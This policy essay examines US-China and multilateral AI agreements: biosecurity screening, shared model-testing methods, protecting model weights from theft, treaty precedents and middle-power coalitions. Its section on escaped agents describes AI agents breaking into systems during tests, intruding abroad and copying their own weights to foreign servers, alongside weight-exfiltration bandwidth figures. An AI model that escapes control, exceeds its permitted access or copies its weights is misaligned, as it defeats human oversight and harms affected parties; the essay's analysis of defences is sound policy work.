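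American and Chinese suppliers would still benefit from warning each other about suspicious customers. Mistrust between the two countries makes this difficult, but they could start modestly with a leaders' statement that both will screen, followed by talks between their technical agencies. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already gives them a legal basis, since it requires members to prevent private weapons-making. The Trench found DiNanno's attempt to connect screening with the convention rather strained, but he was right that the two are connected.

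### Comparing tests of new models

Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange testing methods but warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would therefore have to help both countries find dangers without helping either build better models.

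*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses whether cooperation on a topic would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. The same criteria fairly clearly separate the kinds of testing that suit cooperation from those that don't.

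| What the governments might share | How it helps safety | What else it might pass on |
|---|---|---|
| How many times to try each test | "Passed" means the same in both countries | Very little |
| A common form for reporting results | Officials can compare dangers | Little, if it leaves out the model's details |
| Ways to get a model's best performance | Testers find hidden abilities | Ways to make any model perform better |
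| Detailed questions about weapons | Testers find dangerous knowledge | A guide to the weapons |
| Working jailbreaks | Developers can fix them | A means of attacking the other side's models |
| Training methods that make models obey instructions | Models behave more predictably | More useful commercial and military systems |

The number of attempts, in the first row, can decide the result. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95 per cent. Two governments could therefore test the same model and honestly report opposite results. They could fix that by agreeing on the number of attempts, without revealing anything about how either country trains its models.

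An exchange limited to the first two rows passes all four tests. A government that adopts a better procedure gains from it even if its rival does not adopt it, so neither side has to check the other's compliance. The exchange could take place in the technical talks the two sides have already agreed to hold. Chinese rules treat politically unwelcome answers as a safety problem, and American testers will not want to help with that, so the talks should stick to dangers that both governments recognise, such as attacks on power grids.

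The items in the lower rows should stay within closer partnerships. Britain and the United States can test each other's models for weaknesses because neither expects the other to exploit what it finds.

### Keeping models from thieves

In May 2026, Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A thief who copied a model's trained parameters, or weights, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Neither government seems to have published such a protocol.

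Both governments would lose if criminals stole a powerful model, and each gains by protecting its own companies' models whatever the other does. But each government probably also wants to steal from the other, and if it gave the other security advice that kept out all intruders, that advice would keep out its own spies too.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The two governments could share advice up to that level with little effect on their intelligence services' ability to spy on each other.

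Some useful advice on preventing model theft is hardly secret, such as limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a gigabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the copy would take nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Each government could require such a limit under its own law.

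Joint inspections would be a mistake, because a thief could use a report on a company's weaknesses to find where to break in. The precedent for even milder cooperation is discouraging. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began sharing methods for guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, but the work stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

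An agreement on theft would also do nothing about open-weight models, since anyone can download them. It would protect closed models, most of which are American, so China has less reason to care about it. China might care more if its own companies stopped publishing their best models.

### Stopping agents that escape

Escaped agents are the narrow risk with the most evidence from 2026. Delangue told the Security Council that his company's experience showed the need for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, dpa-AFX reported. The incident channel is meant for disclosure, but governments could also help each other stop an escaped agent and find out what it did.

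How well that would work depends on where the agent runs. If it is still on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, and the victim needs only the technical details that a good incident warning would contain anyway. Most of these details reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The software flaws that the agent exploited are more sensitive, because an intelligence service could use them until they are fixed. The developer should therefore tell the software's maker about the flaws first and the foreign government after the repair, unless the victim is in immediate danger.

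The harder case is an agent that copies itself and its weights to a rented server abroad. Suppose an American model did this in Shenzhen. The US government would want Chinese officials to shut the server down, but those officials would then have one of America's most valuable models. They could promise to erase it, but nobody could check that they hadn't kept a copy. The US government might therefore delay asking for help when delay was most dangerous. This case fails the second test, and the only good answer is better security at home.

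For the easier case, the United States and China could use their existing computer emergency teams, which already exchange technical warnings with foreign counterparts. They could add a category for AI agents and agree to answer within hours any request to preserve records or block an address. Cybercrime treaties would help less. The United States belongs to the main European one but China does not, and such treaties deal with people who break in on purpose, whereas the developer of an escaped agent did not intend a crime.

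Both governments could accept a promise to help stop only those AI agents that act without any government's orders, because it would not restrict espionage. But a government could then disown an attack by claiming that its agent had escaped, which is one more reason to insist on records.

### Would narrow deals slow the race?

None of these measures would slow the race to build more powerful AI, and they could make it harder to stop. Suppose they cut the danger in the earlier worked example from high to low. If both states were racing anyway, each would get a payoff of 1.2 instead of 0. But each would now gain 0.6 by breaking an agreement to stop, so the agreement would need enforcement, whereas before trust was enough.

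That is a poor reason to leave people exposed to a preventable pandemic, but it shows why advocates of a broad treaty worry about narrow ones. They also fear that politicians will sign something easy and declare the problem solved. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests gives some support to this fear. Washington and Moscow had disagreed about how many inspections they would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so they left underground tests legal and banned all others, which each could detect from a distance. Fallout declined, and so did public pressure for a full ban. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, and a full ban has still not entered into force.

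Defenders of narrow deals can reply that the alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty at all, and that the fallout was harmful in itself. They can also argue that officials who cooperate on small matters get to know each other and build tools they can use later. The BWC's members have met for half a century without agreeing on inspections, which suggests that regular contact alone is not enough. The argument about tools is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to every narrow deal. An agreed way to test models would be useful under almost any later limit on AI, while screening DNA orders could save a great many lives but would not bring such a limit closer.

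## Can an agreement between two powers work without other states?

An agreement between the United States and China could restrain most frontier AI development for a few years, but it would probably need other states' cooperation to last longer. Some of these states make the machines that produce AI chips, many host data centres, and all can download open-weight models. They would also suffer from an AI accident without having any say in the rules.

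### Why start with two?

The United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. These figures are rough and somewhat old. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found a similar split, with about 75 per cent of capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but it covered only a small part of the world's total. American companies also own many data centres abroad, so the US government's reach extends beyond the capacity located in the United States.

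Two governments can also reach a deal more easily than 20. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 81 per cent with two governments and 12 per cent with 20. In reality, governments influence one another, and negotiators can go ahead without a few that refuse. More often, negotiators weaken the text until nobody objects, as the G20 ministers did with the Carolina Principles.

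A two-party deal is also simpler to enforce. If China broke it, the United States could stop complying, and China would know why. In a group of 20, each member may hope that others will punish the violator so that it doesn't have to.

### How long could two hold back the rest?

If the two powers have 90 per cent of the world's computing capacity, they have nine times as much as all other states combined. If they froze theirs while the other states' capacity grew fourfold each year, the others would catch up after ln 9 / ln 4 = 1.6 years. If the other states' capacity only doubled each year, catching up would take 3.2 years.

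A developer outside the deal could break a limit on model size sooner than that. The rest of the world would start with about 2 million frontier AI chips, and 100,000 H100s can match Grok 4's training compute in under five months. Few companies outside the two countries have the money or skill to use that many chips well, but a freeze would give them a strong reason to try.

The two powers could try to stop them by withholding chips, but Washington has found that it cannot control the supply alone. After it restricted exports to China in October 2022, it spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines, which both did in 2023. The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) calls the machines of the Dutch company ASML as vital to the AI boom as Nvidia's chips. Washington has leverage over ASML because the company's most advanced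 machines use light sources that it makes in San Diego. TSMC's factories are a harder problem, since Taiwan probably could not sign an agreement that included China.

Most of the best open-weight models come from China and the United States, so a deal between the two could stop the flow of new ones. But people in other countries would keep the copies they already have, and could train them further in a small data centre to give them new skills.

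### The states without a voice

A two-power agreement would give no say to countries such as Australia, which has already suffered an intrusion by an American model. Developing countries have complained about such exclusion for some time. CSIS noted that when the UN launched its AI dialogue in 2025, Iraq spoke for a large group of them and asked for action on gaps in equipment and skills. China warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". An exclusive deal with the United States would therefore embarrass China, especially in front of the countries that joined its new AI organisation.

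The other states could also lose from a deal that worked. Two powers that agreed to restrain everyone's AI might keep the best systems for themselves and charge others heavily for access. Other states would therefore have good reason to distrust a limit that only those two had written, even if its stated purpose was safety.

### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The three countries then invited every other state to join, and more than 100 had signed by the following spring.

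The other states that joined received no money or technology, and they had no real influence because each of the three original parties could veto any amendment. But they were exposed to less radioactive fallout, and since most had no plans to build a bomb, they gave up almost nothing.

France and China, the states with the most reason to test, stayed out of the treaty. John F. Kennedy hinted at nuclear help for France if it signed, but Charles de Gaulle turned him down. China called the treaty a fraud and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Together, the two countries carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after the treaty, the last in 1980. The three original parties had carried out more than 400 before it, so their restraint still ended most atmospheric testing.

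Restraint by most AI developers would still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even though a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause one, whereas fallout accumulates with each explosion. If ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. If an agreement stops eight of them, that chance falls to 4 per cent. The benefit shrinks as new developers take their places, so the two powers would eventually need to offer outsiders something.

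### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more of its members. Those without nuclear weapons had to promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967, but they left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it.

Other governments then improved the terms. Mexico and several non-aligned countries pushed for stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. Italy wanted a fixed term, and the final treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors, so in December 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open America's civilian nuclear plants to inspection.

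Non-nuclear states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. They also got some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, which probably mattered more to many of them than the other two benefits.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty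 deserves only part of the credit, because American protection and pressure also kept allies such as South Korea from building a bomb.

### What would AI joiners be offered?

An AI agreement on the same model would need an equivalent for each part of the nuclear bargain.

| Nuclear bargain | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners build no nuclear weapons | Joiners train no models above a cap | They give up commercial hopes as well as a weapon |
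| Inspectors visit their nuclear plants | Inspectors visit their data centres | Companies fear for their secrets |
| They get civilian nuclear technology | They get chips and access to the best permitted models | The supplier can cut off access at any time |
| The nuclear powers promise to disarm | The United States and China obey the same cap | The nuclear powers kept their weapons, so joiners will want proof |
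| Neighbours make the same promise | Regional rivals accept the same cap | It works only if most of them join |

Access to frontier models would probably be the most attractive part of the agreement for other states. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks middle powers, meaning countries with real influence that are not superpowers, should first seek guaranteed access to these models. Such access is less secure than owning a reactor, which a country can run for decades, because an American company can switch off a foreign customer's model in a moment, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The agreement could therefore list the few reasons a supplier may cut off a complying member.

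The two powers would also have to obey the limits themselves. A country considering an AI agreement can see that the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to international inspection, and the United States and China could make a similar gesture by opening some of their own commercial data centres to inspection from the start.

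### Europe's hold on American companies

Other governments can take some measures without waiting for the United States. The EU's AI Act already binds American developers that sell in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue and to order a model off the European market.

Suppose an American developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, earns a fifth of it in Europe, and makes a 30 per cent profit. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion, and leaving Europe would cost $3 billion a year in profit. The developer should accept testing and reporting rules that cost less than leaving would. It would probably leave if staying required it to stop training larger models everywhere, since it could then lose its whole business.

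The EU's AI Act still protects people outside Europe, because a developer that tests a model to meet EU rules will usually sell the same model elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, but Meta refused.

The Act is weakest before a model goes on sale. It generally exempts research and testing before release, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test. The EU could punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model in Europe, but it has little power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

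### Could middle powers act together?

Norway and Finland organised the joint statement of September 2026 that asked UN members to explore a new international institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories also want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

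The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, and the United Arab Emirates, which is buying large numbers of AI chips. Japan, South Korea, the United States, China, Britain and France are not on it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

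France led a smaller initiative in November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its initial backers were six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

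This shows that American companies will promise foreign governments things that Washington will not. But the promises are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa, who supports the text, told Global News that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The American government could also order a company to stop cooperating.

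Several Canadians and Europeans want a more permanent coalition. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, Karadeglija reported. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, a coordinator of financial regulation that Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. An adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* thought Canada could achieve little alone, and said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development.

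A coalition could have more leverage, but its strongest option would be dangerous. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea withheld chipmaking machines and memory chips from American and Chinese chipmakers, they could slow both powers within a few years. They would also lose some of their most valuable exports and invite retaliation, and Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. The three countries are very unlikely to do this for safety alone.

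The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that middle powers also pool their money to develop their own advanced AI. That would make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing but could add another competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams usually make a disaster more likely. A coalition that wanted both safety and independence would have to decide whether to accept the same limits it asked of others.

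### The G20 from Miami to Manchester

The G20 includes both superpowers and most of the important middle powers, so it is an obvious place to bring other states into a two-power deal. But the Trump administration has used the US presidency of the G20 in 2026 to cut its 16 working groups to four, on deregulation, energy, innovation and trade, and to exclude South Africa, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI remains on the agenda under innovation, but the administration wants to discuss adoption and skills more than safety.

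American negotiators also tried to narrow the declaration that leaders will issue in Miami. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) cites two unnamed delegates who said the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender. The Americans preferred immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One delegate complained that the Americans treated the gathering as a backdrop for a photograph of Trump and Xi. The delegates had their own interests in the dispute, but their account fits the public changes to the agenda.

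Britain has much larger plans for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says will take place on 27 and 28 November. He set out four aims:

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
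- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could be a useful part of an offer to states that join an agreement, because the institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But the institute depends on American companies for access to their models. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute in 2026, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

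Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). That method could suit Washington, since national governments would keep control. But the circumstances are less favourable now. In 2008 the crisis had already hit the United States and its government wanted other countries' help, whereas Trump has called the idea of AI taking over a hoax.

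Britain has been careful not to offend him. It signed neither the Norwegian-Finnish statement nor, initially, the Paris Call, although it agreed with Norway in November to look for ways their initiatives could support each other. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says Burnham will probably avoid any major push in Miami and start private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing", but the compact Burnham wants would need American and Chinese approval.

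Burnham also wants an international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order seems mistaken, because if the agreement fails, Britain will have gone a year without either. A domestic law could bind companies that sell in Britain and serve as a model for other countries, though ministers may fear that it would drive developers away or anger Washington before the talks begin.

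### Do treaties outlast leaders' understandings?

The record gives some support to the idea that binding agreements last longer, but there are too few comparable cases to be confident.

| Agreement | Form | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Treaty open to all states | Since 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty open to all states | Since 1970 |
| Limits on missile defence | Two-party treaty | 30 years, until the United States left |
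| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | Two-party treaty | 31 years, until the United States left |
| New START | Two-party treaty | 15 years, until it expired |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Binding executive agreement | Since 1972 |
| SALT II limits on nuclear forces | Signed treaty that never took effect, kept voluntarily | About 7 years |
| Nuclear suppliers' export guidelines | Political commitment by many states | Since 1978 |
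| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment by several states | Under 3 years, until the United States left |
| Obama–Xi cyber agreement | Political commitment by two states | About 3 years at most |

The two-party treaties lasted between 15 and 31 years, while the political commitments between rivals lasted seven years or less. Governments may make treaties about things they already expect to keep doing, in which case the legal form explains less of this difference than it seems to. A treaty can also fail before it takes effect. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in 1979 but asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it.

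The nuclear suppliers' guidelines are the main exception. Governments agreed not to sell sensitive nuclear equipment without safeguards, and the arrangement has lasted almost 50 years without a treaty. Most members already wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and their officials meet regularly. Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could cooperate in the same way, but the United States and China would first have to agree on who should be denied the chips and machines.

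The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have survived, while all three two-party treaties in the table have ended. This does not show that more members make an agreement last longer, because the wider treaties also required less of the superpowers, which could keep their arsenals and test underground. Wide membership also did not keep the United States or Russia in the Open Skies Treaty, which let more than 30 countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another. The United States left in 2020 and Russia followed a year later.

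The Incidents at Sea Agreement may be the most useful example for AI, because it has survived many changes of leader and never needed a Senate vote. A similar agreement on AI incidents could begin with the United States and China and let other states join later. The unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen is much less secure, because the president who takes office in January 2029 could drop it without announcing the decision.
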